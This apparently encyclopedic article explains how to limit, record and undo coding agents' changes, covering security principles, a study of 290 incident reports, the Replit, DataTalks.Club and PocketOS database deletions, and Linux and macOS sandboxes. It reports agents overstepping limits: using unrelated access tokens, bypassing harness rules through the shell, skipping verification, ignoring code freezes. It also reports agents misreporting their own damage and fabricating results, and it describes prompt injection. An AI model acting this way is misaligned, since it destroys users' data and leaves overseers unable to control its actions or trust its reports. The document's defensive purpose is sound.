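# Treating AI coding agents as untrusted processes: limiting, recording and undoing their changes to codebases

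## What it means to treat a coding agent as an untrusted process

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task by repeatedly choosing actions, such as editing files or running commands, and reading the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. In computer security, an untrusted process is a running program that no one assumes will behave well, so the limits on it come from outside the program. The idea goes back to the time-sharing computers of the 1960s and 1970s, which ran programs for customers who did not know one another. Treating a coding agent this way means expecting it to do damage eventually and keeping the limits on its actions, the records of them and the means of repair where the agent cannot change them.

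### How a coding agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, the harness, turns that text into changes on a computer. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the layer of tools, permission boundaries and execution loops that makes a model with no memory between calls into a working agent.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, the version of OpenAI's agent that runs in a terminal. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the local environment and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the cycle, or a tool call, which is a request for one action. If it returns a tool call, the harness performs the action, adds the output to the prompt and sends the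 longer prompt back. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

A coding agent's most powerful tool is usually the shell, the program through which people type commands to an operating system. The shell tool in Codex takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. The command can delete a directory, install a package, copy a file to a remote server or wipe a database. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states that the agent can run any command that the user could run.

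The same guide gives the request "fix the failing tests" as an example. The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. It chooses each step based on the output of the one before, so the user cannot read all the commands before they run, as they could with an ordinary script.

Operating systems have no special category for coding agents. On Linux, a child process inherits its parent's user and group IDs, which the system uses to check permissions, according to the *credentials(7)* man page. An agent that a developer starts from a terminal therefore runs under the developer's own user ID, and so does every command the agent launches. The agent can also read any passwords, access tokens and keys stored in the developer's settings and configuration files. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning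 permissions that a process has because of where it runs or which user it runs as, without anyone having granted them for the task.

Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, point out that developers need elevated privileges to do their work, so a compromised assistant can move from a laptop into the production systems that serve customers. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from the software security foundation OWASP, adds that many developers let the agent act without confirmation. It says a compromised agent could do as much damage as a compromised developer workstation.

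### Where the code lives

Most teams keep their code in Git, a version control system. A developer or an agent edits the working files, which are ordinary files on disk, and saves versions of them as commits. A branch is a named line of commits; technically, it points to the latest commit in that line (Copes, *Working tree, staging area, and repository*). Developers "push" their commits to a shared server, such as GitHub, and then open a pull request, which asks the team to bring one branch's changes into another, usually the main one. Colleagues and automated tests check the changes. If the changes pass, someone merges the branch, which adds them to the shared code.

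Git already makes many errors harmless. According to the introduction on Git's website, a commit is very difficult to lose, especially for people who regularly push to another repository, but they can lose changes they haven't committed yet. An agent does most of its work in the working files, where changes are not yet committed, and a shell command can reach many things that were never in Git.

### Principles from time-sharing computers

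*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms (reproduced for a university course in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). It offered them because nobody had a complete method for building a large system free of security flaws. Such a method was hard to find partly because the requirement is negative, to prevent every unauthorised action. There is still no complete method for securing coding agents, and three of the eight principles apply to them with little change.

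Under least privilege, every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted this mainly to limit the damage from "an accident or error", and only secondarily to guard against attackers. An agent that repairs one test needs to write to one project and run its test suite, but it does not need the key to the company's cloud account. Because the agent works out its steps as it goes, whoever sets the permissions has to guess which ones it will need, and if they allow too little, the agent can't finish the job.

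Fail-safe defaults, a principle the two men credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, means that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If a list of permitted things is missing an entry, a legitimate request fails and someone soon complains, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden things allows the access and may go unnoticed. A harness that blocks only the usual deletion command relies on a list of forbidden things, and an agent can still delete files with a short Python script.

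Complete mediation requires checking every access to every object. Checking the text of a tool call doesn't achieve this, because a script that the harness has allowed to run may then open thousands of files without going through the harness again, though every access still goes through the operating system. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, the enforced environment that limits what a process can reach, covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, as happens when a user clicks "always allow".

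### The confused deputy

Least privilege alone does not protect against a program that needs its authority but uses it for the wrong person. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story he calls "nearly true" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write files in the system directory where it was stored, so that it could collect statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

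Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The part that wrote debugging output had been correct until the compiler received its licence. He concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's permissions, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a way to switch between the two. Some applications soon needed more than two, and at Hardy's last count the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

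His preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and authorises its use. The compiler would hold one token for the statistics file, and the user would hand over another for the debugging file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no token to hand over for it. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin course slides, describes a version for present-day systems, in which a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler the open file instead of its name.

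A coding agent is a deputy of this kind, but far more people can give it directions. Hardy's user could supply a file name, whereas a stranger can supply an agent with whole paragraphs, because bug reports, comments on pull requests, documentation, error messages and web pages all enter the prompt when the agent reads them. Codex labels each item in the prompt with a role that indicates how much weight it should have, but this weighting happens inside the model and is not an access check. OWASP uses the phrase "confused deputy at scale" for what it considers the worst case, review bots that run automatically on incoming pull requests while holding an organisation's secrets.

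### What "untrusted" does and does not mean

Treating a coding agent as untrusted doesn't imply that it is malicious, or even bad at programming. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

- **Overeager behaviour.** The agent works towards the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent met an authentication error and began to search configuration files for other access tokens.
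- **Honest mistake.** The agent misjudges the blast radius, for instance by treating a shared resource as one that exists only for testing.
- **Prompt injection.** Someone has planted instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user.
- **Misaligned model.** The model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the first half of 2026 that it did not then see this in practice, a statement that can only cover the models of that time.

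Anthropic concludes that blocking the action is the right defence in all four cases. If the agent's process has no password for the production database, it cannot delete that database, whatever led it to try. This helps because the reasons are hard to tell apart in advance. Overeager behaviour, in particular, looks like ordinary problem-solving and involves no hostile reasoning to detect. Anthropic blocks actions with an action classifier, a model that judges tool calls before they run, but the same argument applies to withholding a password or making a disk read-only.

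The argument has two weak points. First, some of the four causes are more likely than others to lead to a way around a limit. When a mistaken command fails, the agent may not try again. An overeager agent may look for another way. In another of Anthropic's examples, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with a flag that skipped verification. An attacker who plants instructions can write them with the limit in mind. A limit meant to cover all four causes must therefore withstand deliberate attempts to get around it, and a prompt asking the agent to be careful isn't strong enough. Second, an agent can do harm using only the permissions its task requires. If it is allowed to edit source code, it may write a serious bug into it, and no restriction on file access will prevent that.

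### The arithmetic of eventual error

Suppose that each action has a chance p of doing harm, and that actions are independent, so that the outcome of one tells us nothing about the next. The chance that one action does no harm is 1 − p, and the chance that n actions in a row do none is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one harmful action is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

As an illustration, if the chance p that an action is harmful is 1 in 100,000, and the number of actions n is 10,000 a day (fifty requests of 200 tool calls each), the chance of at least one harmful action is about 9.5% in one day. It passes 50% after a week and reaches 98% after 40 days. With a model that errs a tenth as often, the chance is about 33% after 40 days and reaches 98% after 400. Better models delay the first harmful action, but teams tend to give them more work, which shortens the delay.

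The size of the loss depends on more than its likelihood:

expected loss = n · p · [r · (cost of restoring) + (1 − r) · (cost of permanent loss)]

Here n · p is the expected number of harmful actions, and r is the share of them from which the team can recover. In an invented example, a restore costs $200, a permanent loss costs $50,000, and n · p is 0.1 a day, as above. If half of the harmful actions are recoverable, the expected loss is $2,510 a day. Halving the error rate reduces it to $1,255. Raising the recoverable share to 99% instead reduces it to about $70. To get the same result from the error rate alone, the team would have to cut it by a factor of 36. The advantage of raising r disappears when a permanent loss costs little more than a restore. In software the difference in cost is often large, because restoring a deleted folder takes minutes, while nobody can restore customer data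 without a copy.

Each control acts on a different part of the formula.

| Control | Term | How it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | p; cost of permanent loss | Some harmful commands fail, and the rest reach fewer files and services |
| Approval by a person or an action classifier | p | A check stops some harmful actions before they run |
| Narrow credentials and repository rules | p; cost of permanent loss | The agent lacks the authority for some actions, and stolen credentials open less |
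| Audit log | Cost of restoring | The team spends less time finding out what changed |
| Attribution | Cost of restoring | One bad change leads the team to others from the same session |
| Snapshots and Git commits | r | An earlier state exists to return to |
| Compensating actions, such as revoking a leaked key | Cost of permanent loss | A new action offsets part of what the team cannot reverse |

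The only remaining term is n, and a team lowers that by giving its agents less work.

### Why the errors are not independent

The first formula assumes that agents err independently, which fails when every agent runs the same model. Suppose a team has 100 agents, each with a 1% chance on a given day of misreading the same clean-up instruction. If the errors were independent, at least one agent would err on 63% of days, and seldom more than two or three would. If the errors were perfectly linked, all 100 agents would make the same mistake on one day in 100, and none would on the other 99. Real fleets presumably fall somewhere between. The expected number of errors is one a day in both cases, so n · p still holds, but the costs inside the brackets may not, because a team that can restore one project in an afternoon may be unable to restore a hundred.

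Linked errors also weaken automated review. If an author agent and a reviewer agent each miss 10% of harmful changes and their errors are independent, only 1% of harmful changes will get past both. When both agents run the same model, the reviewer is likely to miss what the author missed, so the share that gets past both could be as high as 10%.

Harmful actions can have shared causes other than the model. One planted instruction in the documentation of a popular package reaches every agent that reads it. Many agents also load a rules file, a text file of standing instructions, in each session, so a bad line in it affects all later work. Within one session, an early misjudgement stays in the prompt and affects later actions. For example, an agent that has mistaken a shared database for a test copy will probably keep treating it as one. Harmful actions therefore tend to cluster, and a long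 period without one is weaker evidence of safety than the formula would suggest.

### Observability, attribution and reversibility

When an error gets past the limits, recovery depends on three properties of the system around the agent. The next section draws on a study of 290 reports to describe the kinds of damage the system must recover from.

Observability is how fully people can reconstruct the agent's actions and their effects from records. A record of commands is incomplete, because a line showing that the agent ran a clean-up script does not show which files the script removed. Gumbley and Ryan therefore recommend logging an agent's changes to the file system, its calls to outside tool servers, and its changes to the packages that a project uses.

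Attribution links a change to the agent, model version, session and responsible person behind it. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity to which a system grants authorisations a principal, and they treat the principal as the unit of accountability. An agent that runs under a developer's ID is not a principal of its own, so the operating system records its deletions as the developer's. OWASP wants teams to record which developer approved each AI-generated change and which tool and model version produced it, and it holds the developer who commits the code responsible. Recording the model version also helps teams find related mistakes, because if a model's errors are linked, one bad change is a reason to check the others it made that week.

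Reversibility is how easily and completely people can return the system to an earlier state. It varies from one action to the next within a single session. Claude Code, for example, saves a copy of each file before editing it, but Anthropic states that these copies cover only file changes, not actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems. Reversibility also depends on observability. A team with good backups but no record of what the agent changed must either guess what to restore or restore everything and lose the sound work done since the last backup.

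## How coding agents have damaged files and data

In the expected-loss formula, p (how often an agent's action does harm) and r (the share of harmful actions a team can recover from) have to come from real cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, and is presented as the first systematic study of the problem. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run every command without asking.) The study gives a rough idea of r but no idea of p, and is most useful for showing how the damage happens. Three well-known incidents add detail because the people who lost the data published their own accounts.

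### The 290 reports

The researchers collected reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub issues, the public pages where users report faults to developers. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database (11), a US government catalogue of security flaws. The reports cover thirteen harnesses, most often Claude Code (97), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

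They sorted the reports into three groups:

- 158 incidents, with confirmed harm
- 49 exploits, in which someone demonstrated a path of attack
- 83 weaknesses, meaning flaws with no demonstrated effect

The researchers first read 100 reports by hand and used them to define categories of impact and cause. An agent then labelled all 290 reports. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed its output by hand and refined the definitions as they went. Their methods section gives no rate of agreement, so figures that depend on judgement, such as how often agents recognised the harm, are less reliable than a count of deletions.

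### What the agents damaged

The impact percentages here cover only the 207 incidents and exploits among the 290 reports, and each one excludes reports in which the relevant fact is unknown.

Overwriting was the most common kind of harm, at 44%. Agents emptied files, replaced source code with placeholders or replaced real content with generated data. Deletions made up 39% and leaks of secrets 17%. Some deletions began as precautions. In one report, Anthropic's Cowork agent copied a set of legal documents and then deleted the originals. The files on the disk were empty stand-ins for documents stored in Apple's iCloud, so the copies were empty too, and the user lost 110 documents.

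In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). Agents often have good reason to work outside the project folder, since programs read settings from the user's home directory and package managers write to shared folders. But one agent that was installing a tool server corrupted a settings file outside the project, then deleted the file and the access tokens in it.

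Among cases with a known outcome, 40% involved permanent loss. The user lost everything affected in 23% of cases and part of it, such as work not yet committed to Git, in 17%. Another 31% were easy to reverse, often with one Git command, and 29% took real effort to reverse, such as restoring from backups. These figures would put r at about 0.6.

Git offered limited protection, partly because agents used Git itself to do the damage. One ran a hard reset, which returns the working files to an earlier commit, and destroyed two days of uncommitted infrastructure work. Another deleted the contents of a project's top folder instead of a build subfolder, including the hidden directory in which Git stores its history. That directory held at least 76 commits that the developer had not yet pushed to a server.

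### Causes in the model, the harness and the user

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports. They found a cause in the model in 168 reports, in the harness in 218 and in the user's review of actions in 105. These counts total more than 290 because a report can have several causes. The subcategories also overlap.

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | **168** | |
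| Wrong goal | 76 | A user asked the agent to archive files, and it deleted them |
| Wrong scope | 50 | Told to delete only the files it had created, the agent deleted all the project's code |
| Incorrect tool use | 27 | The agent tried to delete a file named "~", which the shell reads as the user's home directory |
| Ignored instruction | 38 | The agent dropped three days of saved work despite a written ban on that command |
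| Evicted instruction | 28 | The harness condensed a long session, and the user's limits on Git commands dropped out of the prompt |
| Prompt injection | 21 | A web page led the agent to read passwords and send them to an attacker |
| **Harness** | **218** | |
| Shell loophole | 77 | The harness refused to open a file with its own tool, and the agent read it through the shell |
| Filter that ignores effects | 52 | A rule blocked the usual deletion command but not the equivalent in Python |
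| Poorly fitting sandbox | 41 | The sandbox stopped builds and tests from running |
| Rigid policy | 130 | A fixed rule allowed every write in the project, and the agent discarded uncommitted work |
| **User** | **105** | |
| Automatic approval | 80 | The user switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them |
| Uninformative prompt | 31 | The user approved a routine-looking setup script without seeing what it contained |

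The harness figure is the largest, but harness faults did not necessarily do the most damage. The figure includes weaknesses, which had no demonstrated effect, and GitHub issues are the natural place to complain about a harness. Some complaints are about too much protection. In one, Claude Code kept asking for approval of every edit after the user had chosen to allow them all. That fault pushes people towards switching the prompts off, but it does not itself delete anything.

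Wrong actions by the model (the first three rows of the table) account for 130 reports after removing overlaps, compared with 21 for prompt injection. For most of these users, the agent misread the task or went further than they wanted, with no attacker involved.

Better models will not fix the problem of evicted instructions, because a model can't follow a rule that is no longer in its prompt. The harness condenses the text in long sessions, where a lot of work is at stake.

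The tool, the user and the model can all contribute to a single reported incident. One Cursor user turned off delete protection entirely because it blocked the agent from clearing out duplicate files, a legitimate job. The agent later deleted 90% of the project, an error that the protection might have prevented.

### What public reports cannot show

The study can't be used to calculate how often agents cause harm per session, because public reports don't supply the total number of harmful sessions or of all sessions. The 158 incidents come from products that the researchers say have millions of users. The number of harmful events would be about 15,800 if one in 100 led to a public report, or about 1.6 million if one in 10,000 did, and the data don't favour either rate.

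People are also probably more likely to write about losing years of teaching materials than about a file they restored in ten seconds. The 40% figure for unrecoverable harm is therefore probably too high for harmful actions as a whole, and r is probably too low.

By contrast, unnoticed leaks and subtly wrong edits are probably more common than the sample suggests, because people seldom report harm they haven't seen. In 83% of the reports where the user's awareness was known, the user noticed the harm immediately. The users who never noticed (8%) appear in the data mainly because security researchers reported their cases, which were typically thefts of credentials.

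Claude Code has 97 reports and GitHub's Copilot 28, but the counts can't be used to rank the products, because heavier use or users' greater readiness to file public issues could produce the same gap. The collection stops in March 2026, so it provides little evidence about models released since.

None of this weakens the reports as evidence of how these failures happen. A single case of an agent reading a forbidden file through the shell is enough to show that the rule against reading it doesn't protect the file.

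### Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online service where people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, spent nine days using it to build an application. The agent then deleted the live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

The failure began with Replit's use of a single database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team had assumed were separate. During a session, the agent ran queries that came back empty and responded with destructive commands. Because there was no separate test database, those commands affected real records instead of sample data. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reproduced a post in which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that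 an agent in development had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable.

Lemkin had instructed the agent to observe a code freeze, a period in which no one is to change the software, and had repeated the instruction in eleven warnings in capital letters. All of these warnings were text in the model's prompt. According to SaaStr, Replit had no way to enforce a freeze at the time, so the agent could still write to the database.

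The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin at first believed it, but the claim was false, and SaaStr got its data back. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint that also reversed database changes, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*.

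Some of the details are uncertain. The Stack noted that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and it doubted that a quickly built experiment should be called "production". The account of the empty queries seems to rest largely on the agent's own explanation. But Masad's statement and the later changes to the product support the two main facts, that the database was shared and that the rollback worked.

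Replit began giving each application separate development and production databases, and by default it restricted the agent to the development database. It also gave the agent access to the documentation and announced a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it was an enforced freeze.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev, describes how Claude Code deleted the database for DataTalks.Club's course software on the night of 26 February 2026. The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores.

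The tool involved was Terraform, which creates and removes cloud infrastructure to match a written configuration. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file, and the command `terraform destroy` removes everything on that list. The list doesn't appear in the command, so the same command can delete one test server or a whole company's systems.

Grigorev was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud, AWS. The agent advised him to keep it apart from the course platform. He combined the two to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The errors then built on one another:

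1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. With no list, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create it again.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. While the agent was doing this, he copied the old Terraform folder across so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked it, and the old state file, which described the production system, replaced the current one. Grigorev did not notice.
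4. The agent could not finish the clean-up one resource at a time. It proposed `terraform destroy` on the grounds that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly.
5. Grigorev found that reasonable and let it run. Terraform removed the database, the network, the load balancers and the servers of the course platform.

The proposal would have been sound if Terraform had still been using the newer state file, which listed only the duplicates. Grigorev was reading along, but he could not tell from the command alone which state file Terraform was using. He had told the agent to remove only the duplicates, but its permissions did not enforce that limit. The agent could delete anything his AWS account could delete, and he had not turned on deletion protection for the database.

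The automatic snapshots disappeared along with the database. Grigorev could see a record that AWS had made a backup at 2 a.m., but he could not open it. He paid for a higher support tier, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. AWS staff found a snapshot that his console did not show and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. He wrote that without the snapshot, the data from the older courses would have been permanently lost.

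Grigorev blamed himself, mainly for delegating the review of Terraform's plans and for never testing a full restore. He now runs every Terraform command himself. He also set up backups that Terraform does not manage, and a nightly job that restores the latest one and checks that it works.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, more than 30 hours later, when he still did not know whether he would get the data back.

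The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the disk storage that the hosting company Railway attaches to a database. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent used it to delete the production volume with a single request to Railway, and the whole process took nine seconds.

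Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's project rules were both meant to prevent destructive actions. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Its intention was clear, but its wording didn't cover a request to delete a cloud volume. A rule that did cover it would still have been only text in a prompt. Railway's server checked that the token was valid and carried out the request.

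Abdelwahab gave Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirming that the token allowed access to the entire account. Crane had complained that Railway offered no tokens with narrower access. Abdelwahab replied that it did, but conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. He also said that a volume deleted through the website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while the older API that the agent used deleted it at once.

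Accounts of the recovery conflict mainly because they describe different days. Crane wrote on the Saturday that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted with it, and that his newest usable copy was three months old. He restored from that copy and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data, and Crane confirmed this in a post that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) dates to 27 April.

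Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, and Crane both said the restore took 30 minutes, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Cooper counted from when he and Crane were in contact, not from the deletion. The rental firms had already gone a Saturday without their recent records.

A second set of backups saved the data. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway stores "disaster backups" off-site for every customer, even those who haven't set up backups. The deletion had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the website. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface and to the backups.

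This rescue depended on how the agent had deleted the data. In a Railway forum thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer who had erased data with a command inside the database asked for the same help. The reply was that the two situations were very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway keeps a snapshot for such cases. An agent that empties the tables but leaves the volume in place may do a business just as much harm, with less chance of recovering the data.

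### An allegation from September 2026

A more recent case is similar, but it rests on one developer's since-deleted Reddit post, which nobody has independently verified. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer asked Claude Code to repair a set of programs for analysing stock options and to work only on copies. One job involved rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 Windows junctions, which are folders that point to another place on the disk. These junctions pointed to the live files.

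TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that the agent wrote its own clean-up script, with a safeguard for linked folders that did not cover the directories nested beneath them. The script allegedly deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 48,218 were live. It also destroyed the objects in which Git stores the contents of past versions, so Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files.

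If the post is accurate, nothing enforced the instruction to leave the originals alone, and the agent had unnecessary write access to them. Recovery differed from the three earlier cases, in which Replit, AWS and Railway each held a copy that the customer either could not see or did not know about. This developer had no copy on a remote server. The post gives some reason to doubt that newer agents have eliminated the problem, though one unverified post can't establish a trend.

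### When agents misreport their own damage

Evidence suggests that an agent's account of its own errors needs checking. Among reports in which the agent's reaction was known, Zhong and colleagues found that the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, acknowledged the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account, which the researchers call lying, in 11%. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred. Another deleted a user's unstaged files, presented old versions as the recovered ones and then deleted everything again.

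"Lying" implies an intention that a transcript can't establish, and many false statements can be explained more simply by missing information. The model receives only what the harness adds to its prompt. A successful deletion command usually prints nothing, and a script may print "done" after removing the wrong folder, so an agent that then reports success has no evidence of the mistake. The Replit agent's false claim about rollback may be an example, since the agent had no access to the relevant documentation. But the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records that the agent also reportedly fabricated test results and data, which missing information doesn't explain.

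Agents' confessions also need caution, because a model writes them afterwards, in answer to an accusing question, with the record of the session in its prompt. It can give plausible reasons whether or not they led to the action. The Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked", and the PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Newspapers quoted both as explanations. The PocketOS statement fits the known facts, but it would also fit them if the model had worked it out from the transcript.

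Agents sometimes report damage correctly. When Grigorev asked where his database was, Claude Code answered that it had been deleted. In the September allegation, the agent reported the damage without being asked, telling the developer to "stop and read this". But true and false reports look alike to the person reading them. Some agents denied damage that had happened, while Replit's declared a recoverable loss permanent. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data that a rollback could restore.

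The providers' consoles were also misleading. Railway's website made surviving backups look unavailable, and Grigorev's AWS console showed no snapshot when AWS still had one. Neither customer knew the data still existed until the provider's staff checked its internal systems.

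## Limiting files, commands and network access with sandboxes

A limit that the harness enforces doesn't depend on the model obeying it, unlike the written instructions that failed at Replit and PocketOS. The harness can apply rules to its own file tools, compare shell commands with a list of patterns before they run, or have the operating system restrict commands while they run. Only the operating system limits a command's effects, because the other two methods check the text of a request.

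### Rules on built-in file tools

Most harnesses give the model a few tools for reading, writing and searching files. The harness carries out these calls itself, so it can check the path in each call before allowing it, refusing it or asking the user. Zhong and colleagues compared the default rules of six harnesses. For a write outside the project folder, Claude Code and OpenCode asked the user, while Codex, Gemini CLI and Copilot in VS Code refused the write and Cursor allowed it.

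Such rules take little effort to set up and are easy to understand, but they apply only to the harness's own tools, so an agent can often bypass them through the shell. Conversely, Anthropic notes that a sandbox setting that stops shell commands from reading a file does not stop Claude Code's Read tool, which follows separate permission rules.

### Pattern filters on shell commands

A command filter compares the text of a shell command with patterns, then allows the command, blocks it or prompts the user. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, Codex had 120 built-in rules in 4,700 lines of code, Copilot had 122 in 5,600 lines, OpenCode had ten, and Cursor had none by default.

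Adding more rules has limited benefit, because the text of a command doesn't determine its effect. Any list of forbidden commands has gaps, and a permitted command can have many effects. For example, `make test` runs whatever commands the project's Makefile specifies, so an agent that edits the Makefile can change what `make test` does without changing the text that the filter checks. To predict the effect, the filter would have to work out what an arbitrary program will do, which no general method can do.

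A sandbox can limit a program's effects without predicting what the program will do. For example, programs have to go through the operating system to delete files in the user's home directory, so a single operating system rule can block all such deletions.

Filters are still useful against honest mistakes, and they can make distinctions that the operating system can't. A push to a test branch and a push to the main branch both look like encrypted connections to the same server, but the commands differ. Claude Code therefore keeps some text rules active inside its sandbox, so a user can, for example, require a prompt before every `git push`.

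### How operating systems isolate a process

A program must make a system call, a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system), to reach the disk or the network. Sandboxes restrict these requests or what they can reach, so they also cover any script or child process that a command starts. Sandboxing therefore comes much closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation than checking tool calls does.

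**Landlock**, a Linux feature, lets a process give the kernel a list of folders and the access allowed to each. The kernel then applies the list to that process and its descendants. Newer versions also cover network ports and some communication between processes. A process can add restrictions later but can't remove any, and it needs no administrator rights. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) points out that Landlock grants access to whole folder trees and can't exclude matching files inside them, so on its own it can't make a project readable while blocking the password files inside it.

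**Seccomp**, also part of Linux, filters system calls by type and by simple arguments. For instance, it can refuse the calls that open network connections. It can't filter by file path, because a call contains only the memory address of the path. But it can pause a call and pass it to a supervising process for a decision.

**Bubblewrap** is a Linux program that uses namespaces, which give a process its own view of the computer. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) shows how Codex uses Bubblewrap to present the whole disk to a command as read-only, then add the project folder on top as writable. Bubblewrap can also put the command in a network namespace with no outside connection.

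**Seatbelt** is the macOS sandbox. The harness writes a profile of allow and deny rules and starts the command under it. The rules can match patterns in file paths, so a profile can allow access to a project folder but block the password files in it. Apple has deprecated Seatbelt's command-line interface, but coding agents still depend on it.

**Containers**, such as Docker's, give a process a packaged file system, called an image, and restrict it with namespaces, a system-call filter and limits on memory and processor use. They share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let a process escape. gVisor reduces this risk by placing a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the process and the host.

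**Micro-virtual machines**, such as Firecracker, give the process its own kernel on simulated hardware. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) proposes a lighter tool for developers' computers but still recommends micro-virtual machines where several customers run hostile code on one machine.

| Mechanism | What it isolates | Start-up cost | Policy during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock and seccomp | Folders, ports and system calls | About 6 ms in Sandlock | Can become stricter; a supervisor can decide selected calls |
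| Bubblewrap | View of files, processes and network | About 30 ms | Fixed at launch |
| Seatbelt | Files, network and starting of programs | 4 to 5 ms extra for small commands | Fixed at launch |
| Docker without administrator rights | File system, processes and network | About 300 ms | No decisions on single calls |
| gVisor | As Docker, with less exposure of the host kernel | About 200 ms | No decisions on single calls |
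| Firecracker | A whole machine, including its kernel | About 100 ms | No decisions on single calls |

The Seatbelt figure comes from Commey and the rest from Wang and Zheng, who used a different computer, so only large differences are meaningful. If a request leads to 200 shell commands, starting a new Docker container for each one would add a minute, while Bubblewrap would add six seconds and Sandlock just over one. A harness that keeps one container open for the whole session has the startup delay only once, but every command runs under the same limits.

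### Sandlock: fixed rules and decisions at run time

Sandlock is an open-source Linux sandbox that addresses a problem specific to agents, which is that someone has to write the policy before the agent decides what to run. For example, installing packages requires network access, but the tests that follow often don't. A policy fixed for the whole job has to leave the network open for both.

Wang and Zheng divide Sandlock's policy into rules that can be settled in advance and rules that depend on the running program. The kernel enforces the first kind, such as whether a folder is writable, through Landlock or seccomp. For the second kind, such as which address the program is trying to reach, seccomp pauses the call and a supervisor outside the sandbox decides. Sandlock refuses any call that neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely.

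A sandboxed command starts as follows:

1. Sandlock creates a child process.
2. The child applies the Landlock rules to itself.
3. The child installs a seccomp filter, which refuses some system calls and sends others to the supervisor.
4. The child waits until the supervisor is ready to receive those calls.
5. The child starts the agent's command, which inherits all the limits.

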